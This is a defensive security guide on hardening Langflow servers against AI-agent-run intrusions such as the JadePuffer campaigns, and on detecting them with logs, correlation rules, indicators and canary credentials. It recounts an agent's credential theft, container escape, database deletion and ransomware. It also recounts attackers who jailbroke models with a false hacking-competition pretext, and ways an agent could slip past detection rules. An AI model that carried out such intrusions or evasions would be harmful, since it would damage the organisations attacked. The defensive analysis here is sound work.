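Clark mentions that Sysdig planted text in the server's replies, so this server was probably a decoy too, and its weaknesses may not be typical of real companies' servers. Clark gives no clock times, so nobody can check the claim that the attack ran "at machine speed". Sysdig later wrote that human attackers seldom get from a container to Kubernetes Secrets because doing so takes considerable expertise, but Clark calls the escape methods textbook.

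### Keys within the program's reach

Every program an intruder starts from Langflow inherits Langflow's environment variables, so a single command prints any keys stored there. Storing keys in a settings file is only slightly safer. An example in Langflow's guide to packaging applications puts an OpenAI key in a file and loads that file into the container image, so anyone with a copy of the image can look for the key.

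Langflow encrypts the keys in its own database, but an intruder who controls the server can decrypt them because the server keeps the necessary secret key in its environment or in a file. The database company EnterpriseDB warns users of its Langflow-based product that one key encrypts all users' credentials, so one break-in exposes them all.

Removing a key from the environment can leave a copy in Langflow's database. Langflow's *Global variables* explains that when the server starts, it imports the keys it recognises from the environment into its database for every user. Owners can turn off this import, but they also have to delete the stored copies and cancel the key with the company that issued it. Langflow's *API keys and authentication* notes that deleting a key in Langflow does not cancel it.

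After the first JadePuffer campaign, Clark recommended keeping AI provider keys and cloud credentials in a secrets manager rather than in the environment. A secrets manager stores credentials centrally and issues them to programs that identify themselves. On its own, it offers limited protection, because a program identifies itself with something it holds, such as a token, and an intruder running code inside the program can present the same token. The intruder can then read any secret the program is allowed to read, which may be every secret in the manager.

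That happened in an earlier marimo attack, on 10 May. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes how the attacker took two AWS credentials from the server and used them to list the contents of AWS Secrets Manager. The agent used an SSH key from the list to log in to a bastion, a gateway machine for reaching an internal network. There it found a database password in a file and copied an entire internal database in under two minutes. The company had stored the SSH key in Secrets Manager, as recommended, but the notebook's credentials could fetch it. A data-analysis notebook is unlikely to need a gateway's key or permission to list secrets.

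Two restrictions would have helped. The first is scope: each program should be able to read the few secrets it uses, by name, and list none. The other is lifetime. Clark's timeline shows that the attacker began collecting credentials at 18:24 and first used one on AWS at 19:26. A credential that expired after half an hour would have been useless by then, although an attacker who knew this would have hurried or gone back for a new one. (Clark's text gives the delay as four minutes and the whole attack as under an hour, but the timeline makes them 62 minutes and almost 69.)

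Narrow permissions take staff time, because somebody has to work out what each program reads and update its permissions when a workflow needs something new. Programs that use short-lived credentials must keep fetching replacements, so they stop working if the secrets manager is down for long.

Many outside services issue only long-lived keys, but a Langflow server doesn't always have to store them. For workflows that run without the visual editor, Langflow has an option that limits each run to the credentials its caller sends. An intruder on the server could then collect only the keys that passed through during the break-in. The calling program has to store the keys instead, so this is an improvement only if that program is harder to reach than the server.

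Kubernetes Secrets need the same care as a secrets manager. Langflow's production guide recommends them for provider keys, but its example passes each key to the program as an environment variable, which is where JadePuffer's agent searched. Langflow can also store its users' keys directly as Secrets. This requires a role that can read, change and delete any Secret in Langflow's namespace. The role cannot list Secrets, which would have hindered the agent of 29 May, but an intruder can still read one by guessing an obvious name such as "openai-credentials". Langflow should therefore have its own namespace. Containers that never call the cluster's API should not be given a token for it.

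Each program also needs its own account on every service it uses. In *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Dheeraj Kumar of the security firm Securonix advises companies to separate application accounts from administrators' accounts and never to give an AI workflow server a database's root login. Separate accounts make recovery easier too. If Langflow and a billing system share one login, the company can't cancel it after a break-in without stopping the billing.

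### Temporary credentials from the cloud provider

Programs on a cloud machine can get temporary credentials from the metadata service, at a fixed address (169.254.169.254) reachable only from that machine. These credentials have the permissions of whatever role the owner attached to the machine. This is safer than storing a permanent key in a file, and Clark recommends it, provided the role is narrow.

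The service responds to requests from anything running on the machine. SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* notes that containers can reach it by default on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. If ten containers share a machine, the machine's role must include the permissions all ten need, and an intruder in any of them gets all of those permissions.

IMDSv2, a newer version of AWS's metadata service, requires a program to request a token before it requests anything else. This protects against attackers who can only make a server fetch a web address. Langflow had a flaw that allowed this. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin*, any logged-in user could make the RSS reader component fetch the machine's cloud credentials. But IMDSv2 doesn't stop an intruder who can run code on the server, because they can request the token and then the credentials.

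The hop limit, which sets how many network steps the token may travel, is the useful setting against that intruder. A container on Docker's standard network is one step further away than the host. Nick Frichette explains on the site Hacking the Cloud that with a limit of 1, the token never reaches the container.

Advice on the IMDSv2 hop limit conflicts. Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* says that requiring IMDSv2 is not enough and that the limit must be 1. AWS's *Configure instance metadata options for new instances* recommends 2 for machines that host containers, and AWS's *IMDSv2* gives 2 as the default on Amazon Linux 2023. The software company HCL also told its customers to use 2, so that containers would not hang at startup.

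AWS's choice keeps containers working when they depend on the machine's role. It is better to give each container its own role before setting the limit to 1, because lowering the limit first may break programs that nobody knew were using the machine's credentials.

The hop limit does not stop containers that share the host's network, like those the agent started on 29 May. An intruder with access to the Docker socket can therefore get around the limit by starting one.

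A firewall rule can also block the address. SentinelOne suggests a Linux rule for Langflow hosts that rejects outgoing requests to the metadata service. That rule applies to programs running directly on the host, but containers on Docker's standard network need a separate rule because Linux treats their traffic as forwarded.

### Other services on the network

Once inside, JadePuffer's agent tried default passwords on the services around it, and in the second campaign it also tried the credentials it had just collected. A network rule that blocks connections to those services stops both methods, while a strong password on each service stops only the first.

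Containers on one host can usually reach each other. The owner can put them on separate networks or, in Kubernetes, write a network policy that lists which containers may connect to which. Langflow needs access only to its own database, the models it calls and the data sources its workflows use, so the owner can block its access to everything else inside the company. Its outbound internet traffic also needs limits.

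These rules are more work for Langflow than for most software, because people use it to connect things. Each new data source needs a new rule, and a team that waits a week for one will look for a way to bypass the rules. On Kubernetes, a network policy can also have no effect, because Kubernetes accepts policies even if the cluster's networking software does not enforce them.

A firewall between machines would not have protected the MinIO store in the first campaign. The code Clark published connects to the store at 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses for itself. A firewall rule could have blocked that access only if MinIO had been on another machine or in a container with its own network.

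Network rules also can't restrict what an attacker does over connections that Langflow legitimately needs, so the account's permissions must. Langflow's database guide recommends a PostgreSQL user with minimal permissions on Langflow's own tables. A workflow that answers questions about orders needs a login that can read the orders table, but not change it or see customers' addresses.

### Why the Docker socket amounts to control of the host

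Docker's tools send requests through the socket to a background program, the daemon, which normally runs as root. An ordinary request can start a container with the host's entire disk attached. Anyone who can send requests can therefore read or change any file on the host, including its password files and scheduled tasks, without exploiting a flaw. Docker advises letting only trusted users control the daemon.

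Attaching the socket to a container as read-only does not help, because the restriction applies to the socket file and not to the requests sent through it. The training site iximiuz Labs lists the socket of containerd, the component beneath Docker, and network port 2375 as other ways to get the same access. Docker accepts commands on that port from anyone who can connect, if the owner has configured it to.

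People attach the socket for tools that need it, such as dashboards that show running containers and systems that build software. After the second campaign, Clark wrote that Langflow requires none of the socket's functions, so the owner can remove the socket without losing any function unless a custom workflow depends on it.

For tools that do need Docker, Clark recommends a proxy that passes on only specified calls. A dashboard, for example, might be allowed to list containers but not create them. The proxy is another program to maintain, and it has full access to the Docker socket, so it must not be reachable from elsewhere. Read-only calls can also reveal sensitive information. The call that describes a container returns its environment variables, and JadePuffer's agent used that call to find the process number it needed for its escape.

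### Containers without root rights

An intruder who cannot use the socket may try to break out of the container directly. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so limiting the requests a container can make to the kernel gives the intruder fewer ways out.

The owner can run the program as an ordinary user, remove the privileges that Linux calls capabilities, make the container's system files read-only and apply a seccomp profile, which filters the program's requests to the kernel. Docker already withholds many capabilities and advises removing any others the program does not need. On 29 May the agent also checked for a route to a kernel flaw called Copy Fail and found it closed. Clark says a strict seccomp profile closes this route.

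Langflow's official image already runs as an ordinary user, but server owners sometimes override this. A setup guide from Bitdoze ran the container as root, though a corrected version removes that setting. People usually choose root because of file permissions. According to Langflow's instructions, the program fails to start on Linux if Docker has created its data folder with root as the owner. The proper fix is to change the folder's owner, which takes one command.

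Clark also recommends noexec, a setting that stops programs stored in the container's writable folders from running. It would block a downloaded program such as ENCFORGE inside the container. But the agent wrote its escape tools in Python, which Langflow needs, and noexec does not stop Python from running scripts in those folders. Read-only files and noexec can also break workflows that install extra packages while running.

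Even with these measures, a container is a weaker barrier than a separate machine, so a company that lets outsiders write Langflow workflows should give each customer its own virtual machine.

### A Langflow server before and after

Suppose a company runs Langflow, its PostgreSQL database and a MinIO store in containers on one AWS machine. The database user name and password are both "langflow", as in Langflow's example configuration. An employee attached the Docker socket so a workflow could start other containers, and later abandoned the workflow. An intruder then gets in through a flaw like the one JadePuffer used.

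| What the intruder tries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and files | Keys for OpenAI and AWS, and a company-wide database login | Langflow's own secret key and database login |
| Langflow's database | Stored keys of every user, which the intruder can decrypt | Workflows, and a few stored keys with narrow rights and spending caps |
| Secrets manager | Every secret in the company | Two named secrets, with no right to list others |
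| Metadata service | The machine's role, which can read all company storage | No answer. Langflow's own role can read one storage folder |
| Internal services | MinIO with its default login, and every database on the network | Langflow's database and a read-only login to the orders table |
| Docker socket | Full control of the host and of every container on it | No socket |
| Breaking out through the kernel | Root in the container with Docker's standard privileges | An ordinary user with no capabilities and a strict seccomp profile |

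The intruder in the right-hand column can still read orders, because Langflow has to read them. The intruder can also delete every workflow and run up model charges to the cap, but cannot log in to the company's other systems.

If the company can make only one change this week, it should remove the Docker socket, which takes minutes and protects every other container on the host. Next, it should reduce the permissions of the AWS key and the machine's role. Network rules take longest because somebody has to find out what the workflows connect to.

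### Testing from inside the container

A test run inside the container shows what an intruder would find, which may differ from what the owner intended when configuring it. The checks that the agent ran on 29 May are a good basis for this test. The owner opens a command line in the running container, using the same user account as Langflow, and tries the following.

| Question | Command | Good result |
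|---|---|---|
| Which keys are in the environment? | `env` | Only those that Langflow cannot run without |
| Is the program root? | `id -u` | Any number except 0 |
| Does it have special privileges? | `grep CapEff /proc/1/status` | Only zeros |
| Are the system files read-only? | `grep " / " /proc/mounts` | The options begin with "ro" |
| Is a Docker socket present? | `ls /var/run/docker.sock` | No such file |
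| Is a Kubernetes token present? | `ls /var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token` | No such file, unless Langflow needs one |
| Does the metadata service issue a token? | `curl -m 3 -X PUT -H "X-aws-ec2-metadata-token-ttl-seconds: 60" 169.254.169.254/latest/api/token` | No answer within three seconds |
| Can it reach an internal service it does not use? | `curl -m 3 ADDRESS:PORT` | No answer within three seconds |

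The first command prints the keys, so nobody should run it on a shared screen or in a system that records output. The metadata check applies to AWS and differs from the agent's, which requested metadata without a token. A machine that requires IMDSv2 rejects such a request even when the container could have obtained a token, so the agent's check can pass a machine that is still open. For Amazon's Kubernetes service, Datadog recommends the Managed Kubernetes Auditing Toolkit, a free tool that tests the same thing.

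According to Langflow's best-practice guide, the built-in production check stops the server from starting without a proper database, outside file storage and an explicitly set secret key. The check does not cover Docker sockets, root rights or access to the metadata service, so it is no substitute for restricting them.

The owner should also test permissions by using Langflow's own cloud role to try to list the secrets manager's contents and read a secret that belongs to another program. Both attempts should fail. In Kubernetes, an administrator can run `kubectl auth can-i --list` as Langflow's service account to see everything its token allows. If the output includes listing or reading Secrets across a namespace that other programs share, an intruder could repeat what the agent did on 29 May, even if the other tests pass.

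## Detecting an intrusion run by an AI agent

Even on a well-restricted server, an intruder can read what the program needs and try to access whatever it can reach. These attempts leave traces in logs, and defenders who read them must determine whether the activity is an attack and whether an AI agent is running it.

Defenders need to act if there is an intrusion, and whether an AI agent is running it matters less. A web server that scans its neighbours and reads password files needs attention whoever controls it. *Researchers Discover First Documented Case of Agentic Ransomware* (Alger, 2026) quotes Heath Renfrow of the recovery company Fenix24, who advises companies not to focus only on whether an attacker is "AI-powered", because the damage is the same.

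### Behaviour that reveals an attack

JadePuffer's agent wrote new code for almost every step, but the code still had to start programs, open connections and change files. Runtime detection and ordinary logs can record those actions whatever the code looks like. The table combines the actions in Clark's two reports with Kumar's list of useful logs, and adds harmless activity that can look the same.

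| Behaviour | Where to see it | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A web application starts a shell, Python or a download tool | Runtime detection on the host | Workflows that run scripts, developers fixing a fault |
| An application's account adds a scheduled task that contacts an outside address | Changes to the scheduler's files | Backup jobs, update checks |
| One server tries many internal services within minutes | Network flow logs | Vulnerability scanners, monitoring tools |
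| A program lists an object store's buckets, then reads files named like credentials | The store's audit log | Backup jobs, deployment tools |
| An application sends commands to the Docker socket | Runtime detection on the host | Dashboards, systems that build software |
| A new container has privileged rights or the host's whole disk | Docker's event log, Kubernetes audit log | Storage, network and security software |
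| A database command creates an administrator directly | Database audit log | Installation scripts, recovery from a lost password |
| A client deletes tables or databases in bulk | Database audit log | Upgrades, clean-up after tests |

Several of these logs have gaps. Langflow ran the agent's Python inside its own server process, so a rule that alerts when a new program starts would miss Python code that only read a file or queried a database. The rule would still have triggered early, because the agent began both campaigns by running small programs that print the user and machine names.

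Network flow logs record traffic between machines, so they would have missed the agent's local connection to the MinIO store. Runtime detection on the host can see such connections.

Watching for Docker commands isn't enough either. Clark reports that in the second campaign, one of the agent's scripts stopped using a command-line tool and wrote directly to the Docker socket. Recording which programs open the socket would catch that script, which a rule that matches the tool's name would miss.

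MySQL does not record every command by default, and an intruder with root access can turn the recording off. The owner therefore has to turn on auditing before an attack and send a copy of the log to another machine. Nacos's own log cannot replace this one, because the agent added its administrator account through the database.

Alerts on deleted tables come late, but an alert on the first deleted table could still have come before the agent began deleting whole databases. The agent also switched off MySQL's dependency check for the entire server, which is a better warning sign than a deletion because backup and upgrade scripts usually switch the check off only for their own connection.

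To detect ENCFORGE, Clark recommends an alert when many files ending in `.locked` appear in folders that hold AI models. The alert on a privileged container is more useful, because encryption is already under way when `.locked` files appear, and the operator could choose a different extension.

### Joining weak events into one alert

Most of the events in the table also happen on healthy systems, and a team that investigates each one will soon start ignoring them. Sysdig's *Defending the battlefield* (2026) describes an alternative called stateful detection, which keeps a record of earlier events and raises one alert when related ones accumulate. A developer may have a good reason to open a shell in a container, and many programs save files to the temporary folder. But a shell that downloads a program to that folder and then runs it almost certainly belongs to an attacker.

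A stateful rule needs a list of events to record, a field that links them and a condition for raising the alert. Sysdig's sample rule, written for its extended version of the detection tool Falco, records that somebody has opened a shell in a container. It raises an alert if the shell then starts a package manager, a program that installs software. The rule links the two events by the session number that Linux gives to programs started from the same terminal.

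Linking events by session number would work badly against JadePuffer. The agent's payloads arrived as separate web requests, and any program that Langflow starts will normally have the server's session number, no matter who requested it. The database's log doesn't contain Langflow's session numbers. A rule that covers both machines needs to use something that appears in both logs, such as a source address or an account name.

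This example uses the times in Clark's first report. Suppose the owner of the database server assigns points to suspicious events, adds up the points for events from the same source address within ten minutes, and raises an alert at five points. MySQL and Nacos would both have recorded the Langflow server's address, because the agent worked through that server. The point values are illustrative, and the example assumes that the root login came less than ten minutes before the other events.

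| Time (UTC) | Event | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 19:34:24 | Root logs in to MySQL from an unfamiliar address | 2 | 2 |
| 19:34:24 | A database command adds a Nacos administrator | 2 | 4 |
| 19:34:36 | A login to Nacos with the new account fails | 1 | 5: alert |
| 19:34:48 | The same address tries Nacos's default login | 1 | 6 |
| 19:35:07 | A database command deletes and recreates the administrator | 2 | 8 |
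| About eight minutes in all | MySQL's file functions look for the Docker socket | 3 | 11 |
| Later | A client deletes the settings tables | 3 | 14 |

The alert comes at 19:34:36, 42 seconds before the agent's first successful login to Nacos. If the steps happened in the order Clark describes, it also comes at least eight minutes before the encryption. None of the first three events alone would justify waking anyone.

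The rule would sometimes raise a false alarm. A database administrator who works from a hotel, resets a colleague's lost Nacos account with a database command and then mistypes the new password would also score five. Such cases should be rare, and a quick call to the administrator would settle them.

The ten-minute window is a compromise between false alarms and missed attacks. If an account averages two failed logins a day at random times, the chance of at least one is about 1.4% in a given ten minutes but about 86% in 24 hours, so a day-long window would add that point to most innocent events. But an agent can easily wait eleven minutes between steps, and then it never reaches the threshold in a ten-minute window. The owner can run a second rule with a day-long window that counts only rare events, such as a new administrator or a search for the Docker socket.

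An agent that changes its address between steps would also escape the rule above. Linking the steps by the new account's name would help, because that name appears in both the database command and the failed login.

The owner of a Langflow server could raise an alert earlier in the attack. A simple rule might trigger when three of the following occur in one container within ten minutes: a program that identifies the user or machine, a read of credential files, connections to ten or more internal services, a bucket listing, and a new scheduled task. Clark's account puts these steps in roughly this order, so the alert would have come during the network scan if the first three steps happened within ten minutes, but Clark gives no times for this part of the attack.

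Joining logs also depends on accurate clocks. The agent's steps were 11 to 19 seconds apart, so a server whose clock is half a minute off would put them in the wrong order. Some cloud logs arrive minutes late, so the rule should use the time an event happened rather than the time its log arrived.

Sysdig reports that 70% of organisations in its 2026 usage study have stateful detections, which cover 91% of those organisations' cloud environments. It gives no figures for attacks caught or false alarms avoided, so the data don't show how well the method works. Cisco has come to a similar view of the problem. In October it released a free rule language for detecting attacks that show up only across a sequence of harmless-looking actions (Townsend, 2026, *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*).

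### What single requests and regular beacons miss

Many security products use signatures, which match known text in a request, command or file. The agent's methods in the second campaign defeated several kinds of signature. It sent the first escape script one line per request, so no single request contained much to recognise. It sent each later script whole, in Base64, an encoding that turns data into ordinary letters and digits. Python then decoded the script internally, so a rule that matches the usual shell decoding command would not detect it.

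Rules that match program names have a similar weakness. The operator's server held a copy of Python whose file name began with the Greek letter pi instead of "py". A rule that lists "python" and "python3" would miss it. Clark found no sign that the agent used this copy.

The payloads in both campaigns went to the same Langflow function, at the path `/api/v1/validate/code`. A rule that flags any outside request to that path works whatever the request contains, and it could have fired more than 600 times in the first campaign. It would need an exception for staff who edit workflows from known addresses. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, therefore goes too far when he says in Alger's article that only runtime detection stands a chance against an attacker that rewrites its own code.

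An alert triggered when the scheduled task runs would be a poor way to detect the first campaign, because the task contacted the attacker's machine only on the hour and the half-hour. A call at 19:30 would have come before the agent added its Nacos administrator, and the next was not due until 20:00. The password repair and the eight minutes of probing could both have happened between those calls. Clark does not give the time of the encryption, so it may have come before or after the 20:00 call.

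A detector based on regular intervals would take even longer, at least an hour, because it needs three calls to measure two equal gaps. But defenders can see the creation of the task at once as a change to the scheduler's files. The calls are still worth searching for in old logs, as Ben Ronallo of the security company Black Duck advises in Alger's article, because they can reveal an intrusion that everyone missed.

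### Addresses, names and file hashes

An indicator of compromise is a trace of a known attack, such as an address, a table name or a file's hash (a string of digits calculated from the file's contents). Clark published indicators after each JadePuffer campaign, and comparing them shows which ones lasted.

| Indicator | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attack | `45.131.66.106` | The same |
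| Server for commands or downloads | The same address, port 4444 | `34.153.223.102`, port 9191 |
| Claimed store for stolen data | `64.20.53.230` | None |
| Ransom note | Table named README_RANSOM | Files named README, HOW_TO_DECRYPT or README_DECRYPT |
| Contact | `e78393397` at Proton Mail | The same |

The operator kept using the source address after Sysdig published it, so anyone who had blocked it would have stopped the visits from there. But the download server was new and ran in Google's cloud, where an innocent customer may later get the same address. The ransom notes and the contact address help identify the attacker, but they appear only after the attack has done damage.

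Two of the published indicators are incomplete. In the first report, Clark recommends monitoring for a "bracket-wrapped User-Agent anomaly" but doesn't describe it. (A user agent is the text a program sends to identify itself to a web server.) In the second report, the hash of ENCFORGE's encryption key has 63 digits instead of the 64 this type of hash requires, so a search for it will never find a match.

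Attackers in the autumn changed addresses far more often. Many used ARTEX, which Vehent's *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (2026) describes as an open-source system released in July 2026. ARTEX uses several agents to carry out a whole penetration test, normally an authorised practice attack, and works with any language model the user connects. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, that have abused it to speed up their usual scanning, password attacks and exploitation of web applications.

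ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October, but copies were already spreading. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), researchers counted 8,427 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet between June and late November, and 7,596 of them appeared after the removal. The researchers counted addresses, so the total includes some consoles twice, and many belong to researchers or hired testers. Half of the consoles were reachable for eight days or less, so a list of their addresses would soon be out of date.

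A file hash for ARTEX would not help detect it on a victim's machine, because the software runs on the attacker's server. The same article reports that the security company ReversingLabs examined 184 builds and found agents that replaced a blocked address within minutes. Published lists of attack indicators are still worth checking against old logs. For live alerts, the article recommends looking for behaviour that persists across versions, such as sign-in attempts exactly one second apart. That interval suggests automation, but an ordinary script could produce it too.

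### The ENCFORGE file rule

Clark's second report also includes a rule for finding ENCFORGE with YARA, a tool that searches files for chosen text or bytes. The rule matches files that contain either the names of ENCFORGE's internal code folders and phrases from its messages, or one folder name and the start of its built-in encryption key. The folder names should remain if the operator recompiles the program, but the key is easy to change.

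YARA will reject the rule as printed because it has one closing bracket too many. Deleting one of the three brackets after `$unique_key` fixes it. Deleting the rule's final bracket instead would also make it load, but the test for the encryption key would then apply to files of any type and size, so the rule would flag a text copy of itself.

Even the repaired rule misses the ENCFORGE file that the operator staged, because the operator had compressed it with a packing tool called UPX. The rule accepts only files larger than 2 MB (2,097,152 bytes in YARA), and the staged file is 1,501,888 bytes. The unpacked program is 4,767,896 bytes and fits the rule. Clark labels the rule as one for the unpacked program, but a company that ran it across its servers' disks could easily take the lack of matches to mean that ENCFORGE was absent.

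Lowering the size limit would not help much, since compression also hides most of the text that the rule looks for. The defender has three better options:

- Unpack suspicious files before scanning them. UPX can usually reverse its own compression.
- Search for the packed file's hash, which Clark also published. This finds only exact copies.
- Scan the memory of running programs, where ENCFORGE has to unpack itself. The defender must first remove the rule's tests for file size and file type, which do not work on memory.

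The file-type test accepts only Linux programs. Clark found working Windows commands in ENCFORGE and concludes that the operator can compile the same code for each system, so detecting a Windows version would require a different test. ENCFORGE deletes itself after running, so a disk scan after the attack may find only the encrypted files and the ransom note.

### Signs that an agent is at work

According to Security Magazine, Sysdig's researchers assumed the attack was automated and asked whether the attacker's script was written before the session or during it. An AI agent would write it during the session, so its actions should look like responses to what it found.

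The attacker can remove some of the proposed signs more easily than others.

| Sign | How an attacker could remove it | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that explain each step | Tell the model to leave them out, or delete them automatically | Almost none |
| Labels such as "pentest" and running task numbers | Change the tool's settings or code | Almost none |
| Quick repairs that fit the error | Add delays, or rehearse on a copy of the target's software | Time, and the repairs still fit the errors |
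| Many varied commands in a short time | Use fixed tools for routine steps | Less ability to adapt |

Comments in the code are the easiest sign to read but the least reliable. Kumar rates them as medium-confidence evidence and warns against using them alone as a detection rule, because people write comments too. Defenders also need the payload to see them, because an ordinary web server log records the requested path but not the code inside the request.

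The agent's comments help once an alert has fired. In the first campaign, the agent used comments to rank the databases it meant to delete, so a defender who read the comments in time would have known which databases to protect first. But comments can be false, as was the claim that the data was already safe on another server.

Repairs are better evidence of an AI agent. Kumar has high confidence in two such signs from JadePuffer, the 31-second repair and the agent's adjustment to a reply in an unexpected format. Renfrow correctly objects that malware has retried failed actions for years, but a retry repeats the same action or moves on to the next one in a list. The sign to look for is a new command that addresses the specific error.

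Clark lists seven versions of the escape scripts from the second campaign, sent between 12:07:01 and 12:12:28, and says that each corrected a specific failure in the one before. A person with a prepared toolkit would have had little reason to send six versions that did not work. A person could still have been passing error messages to a chatbot, as the gaps between versions ranged from 22 seconds to 2 minutes 24 seconds. Morin's test, that an agent does not pause while a person does, gives no clear answer here, because the longest gap left a person enough time to read a reply and type a request, but an agent could have spent it testing.

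The variety of commands is hard to judge because Sysdig has not published how many distinct payloads a skilled human intruder or a large ready-made toolkit sends in the same time. A scanner can also send thousands of different requests from a fixed list. Variety is stronger evidence of an AI agent when later commands use names or values that earlier ones found on the server.

Attackers could also fake some of these signs. Morin describes attackers who told models that they were taking part in a hacking competition, to get around the models' refusal to write exploits. The catalogue number of the flaw they asked about then appeared in the headers, passwords and cloud log entries of the resulting attacks. She calls this a simple new signal but asks how soon attackers will learn to falsify it. A human intruder could add chatty comments to a script in seconds, and a defender who then expected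 the intruder to behave like an AI agent might misjudge what came next.

A more common mistake is to take a company's own AI tools for an attacker's. A coding assistant also writes comments, fixes its errors within seconds and runs many different commands. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. An alert for "possible AI agent" would add to that noise. It is better to check for these signs only after a behavioural alert has fired, and to give each company agent its own account so its work is easy to recognise.

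If the signs do point to an agent, this matters mainly because the attack's next step may come within seconds. The signs are little help in identifying who is responsible, since anybody can run an agent.

### What Wiz found in attacks with ARTEX

In October, Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, published its own indicators of agent activity. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ ломает, ИИ ошибается, ИИ исправляется* ("AI breaks, AI errs, AI corrects") that Wiz had found signs of AI systems working on their own in three real attacks. The headline's reference to AI correcting errors matches the sign that holds up best in the JadePuffer case.

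*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) expands on Wiz's findings from November. Wiz's evidence comes largely from names that the attackers' tools left in cloud logs, which any customer can search, while Sysdig's comes mostly from the code inside captured payloads, which few victims have. Words such as "pentest", "probe" and "recon" appeared in user agents, user names and the names of new resources, often with increasing task numbers. A company that has hired penetration testers will find similar words, so it should compare any matches with the testers' schedule.

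Wiz also tied activity at more than a dozen organisations to one campaign, which it named ARTEX-Harvester, partly because the same sequence of task numbers continued from one victim to the next. Wiz is more confident in some of these links than in others, and a single company could not have made them from its own logs. IP addresses would have been little help because almost every request came through a different home or commercial internet connection, with more than 220 addresses used against one target.

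In one successful ARTEX-Harvester attack, the operator used stolen credentials to read a company's private code. The attack then created new branches of that code, which caused the company's automated build system to expose its secrets. Meanwhile, the operator used a token stolen from an application's container to start a privileged container with the host's disk attached. That container collected the tokens of every program on the machine. One token gave read access to a deployment tool's secrets, which provided full control of the Kubernetes cluster.

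Wiz's sensor raised alerts on the privileged container, on a command that crosses from a container into the host, on requests to the cloud's metadata service, and on new scripts that looked for cloud credentials. After the second JadePuffer campaign, Clark recommends alerts on the first two. McCarthy and Ramati stress that their other rules for the attack also did not depend on recognising an agent framework. Wiz and Sysdig both sell such detection, but their agreement is useful because they were describing different operators and tools.

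Wiz also saw one attack from both sides, because the operator's logs leaked. Such logs are the best check on the signs above, since they can record what the operator asked for and what the model decided. They are available largely because operators are careless. ARTEX's console was open to the internet by default, often with its default password, and many operators never closed it. Vehent reports that the security company CrowdStrike identified ARTEX from settings and session histories it recovered from the operators' servers after attacks on South Korean financial companies. Sysdig has published no comparable records from JadePuffer's side.

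The South Korean attacks also show a gap in the behavioural alerts. Between late September and early October, seven financial institutions disclosed breaches. In the attacks that Vehent describes, the intruders found web functions that returned sensitive fields, tried customer or business numbers one after another to find valid records, and repeated the queries in bulk. Such an attack does not need to start a shell, touch Docker or delete a table, and each request can look like a customer viewing an account. To catch it, a company must log which records each client requests and raise an alert when one client asks for an unusual number of different customers. Because attackers can spread the requests across hundreds of addresses, the company also needs to count them by account and by web function.

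## Using decoys and planted text against AI attackers

Most behavioural alerts depend on several events, but a decoy can give a clear warning from one. If a company creates an AWS key that none of its programs or employees use, an attempt to use that key almost certainly means somebody has stolen it.

Decoy computers, known as honeypots, date to at least the 1980s, according to *SoK*, a research survey by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025). A decoy whose main purpose is to reveal a break-in early is often called a canary. Canaries are well suited to detecting AI agents because agents tend to collect credentials widely and test what they find. JadePuffer's agent did both in the second campaign.

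Ordinary scripts also steal and try planted keys. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers with canary AWS keys in `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords and settings. A thief's script took 53 of the keys and tried them within ten seconds. We can learn little about AI agents from this case, but the same canary keys would catch either kind of attacker.

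### Placing decoys where the agent looked

The first three rows of this table follow the agent's search in the first JadePuffer campaign. The last comes from the marimo attack of 10 May.

| Place | What the attacker did there | Possible decoy | What raises the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow's environment variables | Searched for AI keys, cloud credentials and database logins | An AWS key under a name no program uses | Use of the key |
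| Langflow's database | Copied credentials, keys and user records | A login for a MySQL account with no rights | A login attempt |
| A configuration bucket in MinIO | Fetched `.env` and `credentials.json` | Another AWS key, in a file with one of those names | A read of the file or use of the key |
| AWS Secrets Manager | Listed the contents | A secret no program needs | A read of the secret |

AWS keys make good decoys because AWS logs most attempts to use them, even if the keys have no permissions. The owner should create them in a separate AWS account that holds nothing else, so that a mistake in the permissions exposes nothing. Each place where the owner plants a decoy needs its own key, so that an alert shows which place the intruder has read.

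A decoy key in an environment variable can cause problems if software recognises its name. AWS's software libraries automatically use a key named `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID`, so a decoy with that name could break Langflow's real access to AWS and cause constant false alarms. Langflow also imports AI keys whose names it recognises. A name such as `AWS_BACKUP_ACCESS_KEY_ID` avoids both problems and still turns up in a search for AWS credentials.

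An alert triggered by the use of a decoy key can come late. In the marimo attack, about an hour passed before the attacker tried a stolen key on AWS. An alert triggered by reading the file that holds the decoy key comes sooner, but backup jobs and security scanners also read files, so the owner has to exclude them.

To test a decoy key, the owner copies it from its hiding place, uses it once from another computer, and checks that the right person gets the alert and how long it takes to arrive. The owner should repeat the test whenever somebody rebuilds the server. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026), a sponsored article by a company that sells planted credentials, warns that a decoy that disappears unnoticed is worse than none, because the team still believes it is protected.

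Defenders can also put canaries in build systems, which the ARTEX-Harvester attackers used to extract secrets. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free tool for GitHub's build service that puts canary AWS and SSH keys in credential files, environment variables and memory at the start of each job.

### Whether agents take the bait

AI agents have attacked decoys outside laboratories. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* ("An AI agent tried to hack a fake AWS server"), reports that Amazon's decoy network recorded an agent attempting an intrusion almost on its own in 12.7 minutes.

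Several of the larger controlled tests come from Tracebit, a company that sells canaries. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, summarises 951 attacks by ten models on a test AWS account. In 95.9% of the runs that compromised the account, a canary raised an alert before the first critical action, with a median lead of eight minutes.

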